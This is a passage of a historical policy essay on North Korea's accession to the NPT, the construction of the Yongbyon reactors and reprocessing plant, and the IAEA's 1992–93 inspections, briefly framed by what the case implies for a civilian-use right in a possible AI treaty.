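# North Korea's Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and What It Implies for a Right to Civilian AI

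## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows and how plutonium is made

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in December 1985. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to get them. On 10 January 2003 the North Korean government declared that it could "no longer remain bound to the NPT", a step no party had taken before (International Peace Institute, 2010). In October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. No other state has left the treaty. Iran has talked of leaving, but the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council said in September 2026 that it had not decided, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). North Korea's case bears on artificial intelligence because an international agreement on AI might offer states the same bargain as the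 NPT, in which they give up the dangerous uses and keep a guaranteed right to the civilian ones. If a state could use that right to gather most of what it needs for the dangerous uses and then withdraw, the guarantee would undermine the agreement.

North Korea is often said to have built its nuclear capability "under treaty protection", which is partly true. Understanding which part is true requires some knowledge of what the treaty permits and a little nuclear chemistry.

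### What the parties promise

The NPT has eleven articles, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices" from anyone, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in manufacturing them. The treaty does not mention plutonium, enrichment or reprocessing.

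Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections, seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state does this by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. A state that joins late has to open negotiations by the day it joins and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. North Korea's deadline was the middle of 1987. Its agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), almost five years late.

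Safeguards work much like a bank audit. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", measures what enters, what leaves and what is in stock, and reports the figures. Inspectors then take their own measurements, and the agency states how much material is unaccounted for and how large the measurement error might be. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The aim is "timely detection" of any diversion large enough to matter, and deterrence through the risk of getting caught. Inspectors have no power to physically stop a diversion. The IAEA's governing board can demand urgent action from the state and report it to the UN Security Council, where any further action depends on what the members are willing to do.

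In return, Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they keep to Articles I and II. (Article I is the nuclear-weapon states' promise not to hand weapons over or help others build them.) Parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Mark Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, reads the article narrowly in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026). On this reading, states already had the right as sovereigns, the treaty recognises it without enlarging it, and it does not cover programmes that run in secret or produce weapons. The promise of exchange also does not oblige any particular supplier to sell. The United States made this clear during the negotiations, and the main exporting countries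 have since agreed on stricter controls for the most sensitive equipment.

Article X lets a party withdraw from the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of those events. The withdrawing state itself decides whether the events are grave enough, though lawyers dispute how far the Council may overrule it. In *NPT Withdrawal* (2005), George Bunn and John Rhinelander explain that the notice period exists to give the Council a chance to act, and they urge the Council to start using it.

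### Whether a party may make its own nuclear fuel

Two technologies sit on the border between Article II and Article IV. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both can supply fuel for power stations or the explosive core of a bomb, so it matters whether a non-nuclear-weapon state may have them.

Bunn and Rhinelander write that the NPT has "usually" been interpreted as letting non-nuclear-weapon states produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium so long as they do not make weapons from them. The production has to be under safeguards. The negotiating record supports this interpretation. In the 1960s the United States told other delegations that the treaty would not prohibit a state from enriching uranium, or from stockpiling the product, if both were under IAEA safeguards, and the Johnson administration repeated this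 to the US Senate in 1968. Goodman gives these statements special weight because the American and Soviet delegations drafted the text jointly and decided together how to answer other countries' amendments. Inspected activities are therefore presumed peaceful, but a state loses that presumption if it diverts material or hides part of its programme.

Two American non-proliferation analysts, Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), reject this in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. They point out that several countries tried and failed to write a right to the whole fuel cycle into the treaty. Diplomats from Britain, Sweden and some developing countries argued instead that the treaty ought to prevent fuel-making. They were told that the matter would come up later, but it never did. Officials in the George W. Bush and Obama administrations nevertheless conceded in public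 that Iran had such a right. The current US government does not. Its representative at the 2026 NPT review conference called enrichment rights "imaginary", according to a guest commentary that Energy Central ran in May.

The failed amendments show that the treaty promises no state a fuel-making plant, which Goodman accepts, but they do not show that a state with a declared and inspected plant is in breach. A breach would require a prohibition, and the negotiators left that out too. In an October 2003 article, which the International Peace Institute quotes, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that states agree to confine enrichment and reprocessing to facilities under multinational control. He evidently saw a gap that needed new rules, since the proposal would have been pointless if the NPT already barred national plants.

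So a state can come close to a weapon lawfully. How close depends on the physics.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. In a reactor the uranium-235 atoms split, giving off heat and neutrons. Some of those neutrons split further uranium-235 atoms and keep the reaction going. Others run into uranium-238, which does not split easily but can absorb a neutron, and this is where plutonium comes from:

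uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

The last two steps are radioactive decays that happen by themselves, with half-lives of about 23 minutes and a little over two days. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes plutonium this way, whether or not the operator wants it. As a rule of thumb, a reactor burning natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A fairly small reactor producing 30 megawatts of heat would therefore make around 8 kg in nine or ten months of steady running.

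The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it. Plutonium-239 usually splits when it absorbs a neutron, but in roughly a quarter to a third of cases it becomes plutonium-240 instead. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction before the explosives have finished compressing the metal and make the explosion much weaker. Bomb designers therefore prefer plutonium with less than about 7% plutonium-240, which is what "weapons-grade" usually means. To produce it, an operator removes the fuel after a short irradiation.

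A power company, by contrast, leaves each load of fuel in for years because fuel is expensive, and by then plutonium-240 may make up around a quarter of the plutonium. The type of reactor also matters. A gas-graphite reactor burns natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant, and changing the fuel early costs comparatively little. A light-water reactor, the common type of power reactor, needs enriched fuel, and the operator has to shut down and open the reactor to remove the fuel. The IAEA's safeguards glossary still classes all plutonium, including plutonium from power stations, as "direct use" material, suitable for explosives without further irradiation or enrichment, unless 80% or more of it is the isotope plutonium-238.

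Plutonium cannot be used in a weapon while it remains in used fuel, where it is a very small part of a mass of uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates it from the rest. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) describes the steps in *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020). The operator first stores the fuel until some of its radioactivity has decayed, then cuts it into short pieces and dissolves them in nitric acid. A centrifuge removes the undissolved solids. The liquid then passes through columns where chemicals extract the uranium and plutonium, most commonly by a method called PUREX, and a final stage purifies each.

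American scientists developed reprocessing during the Second World War to make bombs, and some of the plutonium went into the weapon that destroyed Nagasaki (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). The civilian use, turning recovered plutonium into new reactor fuel, came later. The chemistry is the same for both uses, so an inspector cannot tell a plant's purpose from its equipment alone.

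Enrichment raises the same difficulty. Light-water reactors typically run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons generally use around 90%. Most of the work of reaching 90% is already done by 4%, and the same machines can do the rest. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and enriching it to 4% reduces that number to 24.

### Latent capability and breakout time

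The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. George Moore points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. The IAEA times its inspections so that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between them. Halving the figure would therefore mean inspecting about twice as often, and Moore notes that the agency is already short of money.

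The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into the finished metal parts of a weapon.

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other forms, such as oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
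| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the state already has its plants, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimates exclude the time for transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would take longer, perhaps much longer.

Latent capability is the material, plant and skill that a state uses for permitted purposes but could turn to prohibited ones. Breakout time is how long the state would need to get from its permitted activities to the prohibited result. A country with a reactor, a pond full of used fuel and a working reprocessing plant has a large latent capability and a breakout time of months. If it separates and stores the plutonium, the breakout time falls to weeks, even if inspectors have weighed all the plutonium and sealed the store.

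Sokolski and Squassoni write that any country making nuclear fuel could build bombs "within weeks or months". The agency's own estimates support this claim for a well-prepared country, and it is a better argument than Sokolski and Squassoni's reading of Article IV. They trace the argument to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, in which veterans of the American bomb project concluded that inspectors could watch fuel-making but could not detect a diversion early enough to prevent a bomb.

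Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal. A state could leave its separated plutonium under seal for all of that time, break no rule about nuclear material, and be one to three weeks from finished metal parts on the day its obligations ended. To be that close to a complete bomb, it would also need to have built the non-nuclear parts beforehand, and doing so while still a party would arguably breach the ban on manufacture in Article II. But safeguards centre on nuclear material, and a workshop shaping conventional explosives need not contain any.

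### What ends when a state leaves

A comprehensive safeguards agreement stays in force only as long as the state is party to the NPT. Both the IAEA's model text and Article 26 of North Korea's agreement contain this rule. In September 1993 the head of the IAEA cited Article 26 in a letter, reported in a United Nations document, to insist that the agreement still applied because North Korea had suspended its first attempt to withdraw. Once a state leaves the treaty, inspectors lose their right of access to every plant the agreement covered, including any that the state built and fuelled as a member in good standing.

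In 1977, eight years before it joined the NPT, North Korea accepted safeguards on a research reactor and a small test assembly at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, according to an IAEA fact sheet. This older, item-specific kind of agreement covers only the equipment or material on its list, but it does not depend on membership of the treaty. The comprehensive agreement of 1992 suspended the 1977 agreement. In *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020), John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, concludes that it should legally have revived in 2003, when the comprehensive agreement lapsed. It was still dormant when he wrote, seventeen years later.

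## Building Yongbyon, 1959 to 1991

The Soviet Union supplied the research reactor and test assembly that North Korea put under safeguards in 1977. It did so under an agreement of September 1959, in which it promised technical help with a nuclear research centre. The two governments had already agreed on joint research in March 1956, and North Korean scientists went to train at Dubna, the Soviet bloc's nuclear institute near Moscow. Soviet geologists had searched North Korea for uranium since late 1945 for Stalin's bomb project, though the project's head complained to Stalin that the Korean ore was very poor.

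Soviet leaders were generous to North Korea even though they distrusted its ruler, Kim Il Sung. *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, by the historians Szalontai and Radchenko, draws on Russian and Hungarian archives and attributes this generosity to Cold War competition, in which each superpower wanted to look generous and technically ahead. The United States signed a nuclear agreement with South Korea in February 1956, and South Korea ordered a research reactor from American companies in December 1958. North Korea also signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1959, according to the *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense.

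### The Soviet reactor and the first safeguards

The first trainees came home from Dubna in the early 1960s, and the government began a research centre for them at Yongbyon, about 90 km from Pyongyang. Soviet specialists helped build it and, at first, helped run it. Setting it up reportedly cost about $500 million in 1962 dollars (NTI's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center*). Two North Korean universities had already opened nuclear physics departments to supply the staff.

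The reactor was a Soviet IRT-2000. It arrived in the mid-1960s and started up in 1967, according to Mansourov (1995), a former Soviet diplomat in Pyongyang. Accounts of its original heat output range from 2 to 4 megawatts, which North Korean engineers later raised to 8. It mainly produced radioactive isotopes for medicine, industry and research. It was too small to make much plutonium, but a generation of engineers trained on it.

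The Soviet Union at first supplied the reactor and its fuel without IAEA safeguards, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, and North Korea was reluctant to share operating data even with Moscow. In 1975 North Korean chemists showed that they could separate plutonium by extracting a little from the reactor's fuel in a new laboratory at Yongbyon. North Korea admitted the separation only years later. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, gives the amount as 300 milligrams, less than 1/25,000 of the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

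North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 but not the NPT, which it was still denouncing as unequal and discriminatory. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park 2026) repeats an allegation that North Korea joined the agency to learn about reactor design. The Soviet Union wanted safeguards on what it had supplied, and the 1977 agreement provided them. Inspectors could now monitor the research reactor's fuel, which made it harder to send any more of it to the laboratory. The agreement gave them no access to anything North Korea might build for itself.

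### Refusals from Moscow and a reactor from Britain

The North Korean government repeatedly asked for a nuclear power station. It asked in 1967, and the Soviet Union and its allies refused or evaded. It asked again in 1976, when its deputy premier was so rude in trade talks that the Soviet side called the behavior insulting. The Soviet Union refused, and a Soviet diplomat told a Hungarian colleague that military considerations were a large part of the reason. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building power reactors in East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. South Korea finished its first power reactor in May 1978 and planned six more by 1986. In February 1979, North Korea unsuccessfully asked Czechoslovakia for a 440-megawatt station and uranium-mining equipment.

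That same year it started building a reactor of its own. The "5 MWe" in the reactor's usual name means that it was designed to generate 5 megawatts of electricity. It is a gas-graphite reactor: blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide gas carries the heat away. (Szalontai and Radchenko call it an RBMK, the Soviet type that exploded at Chernobyl, but RBMKs use water as the coolant.)

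North Korea modelled the Yongbyon reactor on those at Calder Hall, a British power station that opened in 1956. They were of a type called Magnox, named after the magnesium alloy that encases the fuel. Britain used such reactors both to make plutonium for its early warheads and to generate its first nuclear electricity, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from the IAEA's official history. (DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.) The design was not secret. A technical report from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for security research, cites an October 1956 article in the British magazine *The Engineer* for information on Calder Hall.

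The old design was practical for North Korea. It did not need enriched uranium, which the country could not yet make. North Korea had uranium mines, and around 1980 it added a mill to concentrate the ore, a plant to make fuel rods and the means to purify graphite. The Institute for Science and International Security (2014) calls the technology fairly simple to copy and straightforward to scale up, but adds that North Korea bought many of the goods for it abroad. The reactor was therefore home-built in its design and construction, but less so in its parts.

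The reactor sustained its first chain reaction on 14 August 1985 and went into regular operation in January 1986 (Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*). North Korea joined the NPT in between, on 12 December 1985.

### How much plutonium the reactors could make

To generate 5 megawatts of electricity, the reactor produces about 25 megawatts of heat. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, and with the reactor running three quarters of the time, a year's output is:

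25 MW × 0.9 g × 365 days × 0.75 ≈ 6,200 g, or about 6 kg

At that rate, producing a significant quantity of plutonium takes about sixteen months. If a bomb needs only 4 kg, the US Department of Energy's figure, producing enough for one takes about eight months. These estimates depend on whether "5 megawatts" means heat or electricity. Mansourov gives the figure as heat, and a reactor that small would make little more than 1 kg a year.

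The calculation also assumes that the reactor ran well, but it may not have in its first years. US intelligence agencies believe that North Korea secretly removed fuel during a 70-day shutdown in 1989 and separated plutonium from it. Their estimates range from 6 to 9 kg. Three years at the calculated rate would have produced about 18 kg, so either the reactor fell well short of that rate or North Korea removed only part of the fuel.

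North Korea also planned two much larger reactors of the same family, of 50 and 200 MWe. Mansourov dates the start of construction on the 50 MWe reactor to 1984, while the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) puts it at about the time the small reactor began operating in 1986. Engineers expected to finish it in 1995. Fischer writes that it could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. By the same arithmetic, this output requires 160 to 200 megawatts of heat, which is plausible for a 50 MWe reactor of this type. A 200 MWe reactor with the same efficiency could make 160 to 200 kg a year if its operators changed the fuel often enough to keep the plutonium weapons-grade.

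The small reactor could make enough plutonium for a bomb every year or so. The two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, could have made enough for an arsenal.

### The "Radiochemical Laboratory"

Around 1987 North Korea began building a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which it called a Radiochemical Laboratory. The building was about 180 metres long and several storeys high. Mansourov puts its capacity at 200 tonnes of used fuel a year. The 5 MWe reactor holds about 50 tonnes, and its operators would normally replace less than that each year, so the plant's designers must have intended it to serve the larger reactors.

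North Korea later told the IAEA that the plant was for research on separating uranium and plutonium, managing waste and training technicians. It also said it wanted plutonium for a future breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, or for mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium used in light-water reactors. It had no breeder or light-water reactor, and its work on a breeder was still at an early stage of study. A better civilian argument for reprocessing is that the magnesium alloy around Magnox fuel corrodes in water, so the fuel deteriorates in storage ponds. Britain routinely reprocessed its own. But this argument justifies a plant big enough to keep up with the spent fuel, and in 1987 only one small reactor was producing any.

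American analysts noticed the reactor before the reprocessing plant. In April 1984 the CIA concluded that the reactor under construction would be able to make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium. A 1985 US intelligence paper found no evidence that North Korea was building a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA's dates are right, construction had not yet begun.

### Why North Korea joined the treaty

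In 1984 the Soviet Union, isolated and under American pressure, began repairing relations with North Korea. It started sending modern fighter aircraft and reconsidered the power station.

The usual account is that the Soviet Union made NPT membership a condition of supplying the power reactors. Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, state this as fact and say that North Korea signed "begrudgingly". Fischer writes only that it has been "widely reported". The formal contract for the station fits this account well, since it is dated 25 December 1985, thirteen days after the accession. Szalontai and Radchenko object that Moscow had decided much earlier. They cite a Hungarian embassy report of March 1985, according to which Soviet planners in Pyongyang had practically reached a preliminary agreement on construction, operation and payment the month before. North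 Korea had also accepted that the IAEA would inspect the station.

The two accounts are compatible if the Soviet Union made accession a condition for signing the contract but not for agreeing to negotiate. Szalontai and Radchenko themselves write that Moscow pressed North Korea to join, and give two reasons. The Soviet Union would have faced sharp criticism for giving advanced nuclear technology to a state that rejected the treaty and had talked openly of wanting nuclear weapons. It also had little control over Kim, so it wanted to constrain him with as many international agreements as possible. Peh and Park add that the United States was pressing Moscow to act.

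Soviet dealings with other countries support the second reason. In 1976 Moscow agreed to build two power reactors in Cuba, which refused to join the NPT but was a dependable ally. Vietnam joined in 1982 and asked for a power station the next year, but Moscow refused. Moscow evidently did not require every customer to join the treaty, but insisted on it where it had few other means of control.

The Soviet Union had offered North Korea light-water reactors, which would have run on enriched fuel from the Soviet Union. Under the terms discussed in February 1985, Soviet experts would have guided their operation for the first five years. North Korea wanted the station finished within five years, but the Soviet side expected to need ten to twelve. In the spring of 1988 the two governments were still arguing over the site. North Korea had joined the treaty to get the reactors, but it never received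 them.

### Why safeguards took until 1992

North Korea let the mid-1987 deadline for its comprehensive safeguards agreement pass and set political conditions for signing, including inspections of American bases in South Korea in return for inspections of its own plants. The United States had kept nuclear weapons in the South for decades, and Kim told the East German leader Erich Honecker in October 1986 that there were more than a thousand of them. North Korea's fear of these weapons was reasonable, but Article III of the treaty does not make safeguards depend on such conditions.

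Other governments complained at IAEA meetings and at the 1990 NPT review conference, but imposed no penalty. North Korea's position eventually changed. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew deployed American tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, including those in South Korea. *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017) describes this decision as setting the stage for a diplomatic push on the North. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kunadze, also threatened to end cooperation on the power station, along with arms sales and supplies of oil and nuclear fuel. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992.

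Radchenko, quoted by Peh and Park, argues that North Korea wanted to sell its compliance "at as high a price as possible". On this view, Kim cared about relations with South Korea and direct talks with the United States, and inspections were the only thing he could offer in return. That explains the conditions he set. If US intelligence is right about 1989, the delay also let North Korea unload fuel and separate plutonium during years when inspectors should have been at Yongbyon. It may have delayed inspections both to bargain and to hide this work.

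### Energy, rivalry or weapons

Outside experts disagree about when North Korea began seeking a bomb. Some say the 1970s, and others say considerably later. The International Peace Institute suggests the decision may have been gradual, with leaders keeping their options open before pursuing a bomb.

North Korea did need electricity. It had been short of energy since 1958, and the Soviet Union raised the price of the oil it sold to its allies after the 1973 oil crisis. The most persuasive evidence for a civilian motive is that North Korea kept asking for light-water reactors for almost twenty years. A government that wanted only plutonium would have had little reason to do so, because these reactors were poorly suited to making it and depended on foreign fuel. The graphite reactor also has a civilian explanation, since North Korea could not enrich uranium and so could not have fuelled a light-water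 reactor it built itself. Szalontai and Radchenko, following the historian Bruce Cumings, add that North Korea built the reactor above ground, although it put many of its important military sites underground, and that for a long time it produced plutonium only infrequently. They conclude that it wanted both a civilian and a military capability.

Rivalry with South Korea recurs in the diplomatic reports. Premier Kang Song-san told the Soviet planners in February 1985 that the nuclear power station had political as well as economic importance, since the South already had one running. The rivalry was also military. The South's president, Park Chung Hee, had started a secret weapons programme in 1969, which the United States later forced him to give up. Mansourov believes that Kim ordered his own weapons programme in the late 1970s, after learning of Park's. The date fits the start of the 5 MWe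 reactor in 1979, but it fits the opening of the South's first nuclear power station in 1978 just as well. Mansourov's evidence is also thin. Much of his account rests on what Kim "reportedly" felt, and he thinks Kim probably never wrote down his nuclear intentions.

North Korean statements about weapons are not much better evidence. In secret talks in 1972, Kim suggested that the two Koreas develop nuclear weapons together. In 1976, two of his diplomats falsely told Hungarian colleagues that the country already had nuclear-tipped missiles. Szalontai and Radchenko read such statements mainly as attempts to create a war scare and draw the great powers into talks over Korea. Hungarian diplomats took the construction plans more seriously than the boasts. In February 1979, their embassy reported that North Korea wanted power stations in order to catch up with the South, with the "hidden intention"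 of being able to make a bomb later.

The reprocessing plant is harder to explain as civilian than any of this. North Korea could have run the 5 MWe reactor for years, learned from it and built the larger ones without separating any plutonium. Instead it began building a plant that could process several times the fuel it had, and gave the plant a misleading name. By 1987 its leaders very probably wanted at least the option of a weapon. Whether they already did in 1979 is much less certain. According to Mansourov, Russian intelligence thought that the military side of the programme went in waves and occasionally stopped when money or expertise ran short.

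### What the treaty protected

The history of the individual plants does not fit well with the phrase "under treaty protection", which suggests that North Korea joined the NPT, used its right to peaceful nuclear energy to acquire what it needed, and built its capability while inspectors watched.

| Asset | Work began | Source | Inspected before 1992? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor and test assembly | Early 1960s | Soviet Union | Yes, from 1977 |
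| Uranium mill and fuel plant | Late 1970s to early 1980s | North Korea | No |
| 5 MWe reactor | 1979 | North Korea, on a British model and with some foreign goods | No |
| 50 MWe reactor | 1984 to 1986 | North Korea | No |
| 200 MWe reactor | Later in the 1980s | North Korea | No |
| Reprocessing plant | About 1987 | North Korea | No |

Before it joined the treaty in December 1985, North Korea already had trained scientists, its own uranium and a reactor that had sustained a chain reaction. After joining, it began building the reprocessing plant, which was essential to a plutonium bomb, as well as probably the 200 MWe reactor and possibly the 50 MWe one. So the phrase is accurate, at least as to dates, for the plant that extracted the plutonium, but not for the reactor that made it.

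Foreign help does not fit the phrase either. The Soviet training and the research reactor came before the NPT existed. North Korea had been able to learn from the IAEA since becoming a member in 1974, eleven years before it joined the treaty. The agency did give it some technical assistance, until 1994. But the main benefit of joining the treaty was to be a Soviet power station, which was never built.

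Article IV also gave North Korea no permission it lacked. Before joining the NPT in December 1985, it could lawfully have built reactors, a reprocessing plant or even a bomb. Joining prohibited the bomb and made safeguards compulsory for all its other nuclear activities. A reprocessing plant was still allowed, but only under inspection, and until 1992 the IAEA officially knew of only the Soviet reactor and test assembly. On Goodman's reading of Article IV, the peaceful-use right did not cover the hidden plants.

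Treaty membership gave North Korea time, because the other parties let it keep the standing of a member for more than six years without the required inspections. They complained about its late paperwork, but they would have been more straightforwardly suspicious of a plutonium reactor in a state outside the treaty. Membership therefore gave North Korea some protection, though this came from the other parties' tolerance of a missed deadline and not from the right to peaceful use.

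If North Korea had met the mid-1987 deadline, inspectors would have reached Yongbyon when the 5 MWe reactor had been running for about eighteen months and the reprocessing plant was barely under construction. They could have measured the fuel in the reactor and put seals and cameras on it two years before the 1989 shutdown. North Korea could still have lawfully built the reprocessing plant and used it to separate and stockpile plutonium under safeguards. But it would have had to account for every kilogram, and the IAEA would not have had to work out years later how much was missing.

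## Inspections and the first notice of withdrawal, 1992 to 1994

On 4 May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report, the inventory against which inspectors check all later findings. The report listed the three gas-graphite reactors, the fuel plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory, as well as the two Soviet-supplied installations that the agency already inspected. It also declared some separated plutonium. North Korean officials said they had removed damaged fuel rods from the 5 MWe reactor and reprocessed them in a single campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the rods contained about 130 g of plutonium, of which the operators recovered about 90 g. The recovered amount is roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

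Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, toured the nuclear sites a week later. The Radiochemical Laboratory was about 80% built and had about 40% of its equipment. Blix said that once finished it would certainly count as a reprocessing plant. His hosts told him that they had gone straight from separating a few grams in 1975 to building an industrial plant, without the pilot plant that engineers would normally build first. Some Western officials suspected that there was a pilot plant nobody had found. The hosts also invited IAEA officials to visit any site in the country, whether or not it was in the initial report.

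### How the IAEA dated the plutonium

Six inspections followed between May 1992 and February 1993. Inspectors collected samples of the declared plutonium and of several kinds of waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The operators had no proper means of sampling the most radioactive waste, so they improvised, and North Korean officials later said some operators had received excessive doses of radiation. The samples went to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and to partner laboratories in Europe and the United States.

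The glove-box wipes made it possible to date the separation. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which forms when plutonium-240 absorbs another neutron. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly separated plutonium has almost none, and the americium then builds up again at a known rate. After t years, the ratio between them is:

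americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. (The formula ignores the decay of the americium, which has a half-life of more than 400 years.) If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every wipe taken in mid-1992 should have shown a ratio of about 10%. The laboratories found different ratios, and the IAEA concluded that there had been at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. According to IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, North Korea denied this.

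The method can give a wrong date. A wipe that picks up both old and new residue gives a date somewhere in between, and americium that the chemists failed to remove makes plutonium look older than it is. Neither error could make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1991, but purifying it a second time could, even if no extra fuel was reprocessed.

A second purification would not explain the other discrepancy. Reprocessing does not change the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, so traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same share of plutonium-240 as the plutonium product from the same fuel, but the shares differed. In April 1993 Blix told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). There should have been other waste that matched the plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the waste.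 The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which meant that it contained more plutonium.

North Korea answered that waste from its 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation across the reactor. It supplied few operating records to support either explanation. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements. The 1975 experiment had taken place in a different laboratory, and adding old plutonium to a sample can only make it look older.

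### How much plutonium was missing

These measurements showed that North Korea had not declared everything, but not how much it had left out, because a gram and a kilogram from the same batch have the same isotope ratios. IAEA inspectors considered two possibilities. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet research reactor than it admitted, the missing plutonium would be a few tens of grams at most. If it had reprocessed more fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, there could be several kilograms.

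Albright estimated the amount for the 5 MWe reactor, using the shutdown of about 70 days in 1989. The plutonium in the IAEA's samples was slightly more than 97.5% plutonium-239, which is typical of lightly irradiated fuel containing 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne. Judging by Britain's Calder Hall reactors, 70 days might have been enough to unload only half of the 50 tonnes in the Yongbyon reactor, but with a second refuelling machine North Korea could have unloaded it all:

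25 tonnes × 0.285 kg per tonne ≈ 7 kg

50 tonnes × 0.285 kg per tonne ≈ 14 kg

Both results are lower than the 18 kg the reactor would have produced if it had run well for three years. This fits an American official's account that it ran poorly for its first year and a half.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | About 0.09 kg |
| US State Department | 6 to 8 kg |
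| CIA and US Defense Intelligence Agency | 8 to 9 kg |
| Albright, plutonium in the fuel possibly unloaded in 1989 | 7 to 14 kg |

The Nautilus Institute, which reports the American agencies' figures, says that South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts made much higher estimates. Peh and Park attribute the range of 7 to 14 kg to IAEA officials, but the calculation is Albright's. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not show whether the amount of plutonium was grams or kilograms. All the larger estimates assume that North Korea unloaded a great deal of fuel in 1989, but nobody outside the country saw it do so. Albright warns that analysts might lean towards high figures because they would not want to underestimate North Korea's plutonium.

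To narrow the range, the IAEA needed complete operating records, the missing waste, or measurements of the fuel still in the reactor, and it tried to get all three.

### Two waste sites and a special inspection

Plutonium is easy to hide, since a few kilograms take up no more space than a fist. But according to Blix's briefing, separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so 7 to 14 kg would have left between 1,400 and 2,800 cubic metres, compared with the roughly 2,500 that an Olympic swimming pool holds.

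In September 1992 two IAEA officials accepted the invitation to visit undeclared sites. One site was unrelated to nuclear work. The other was a building about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory, which appeared to have a single storey and contained some military equipment. That autumn the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs taken over several years. The early ones showed a two-storey building, with two trenches, apparently for pipes, running to it from the laboratory. In later ones, earth covered the lower storey.

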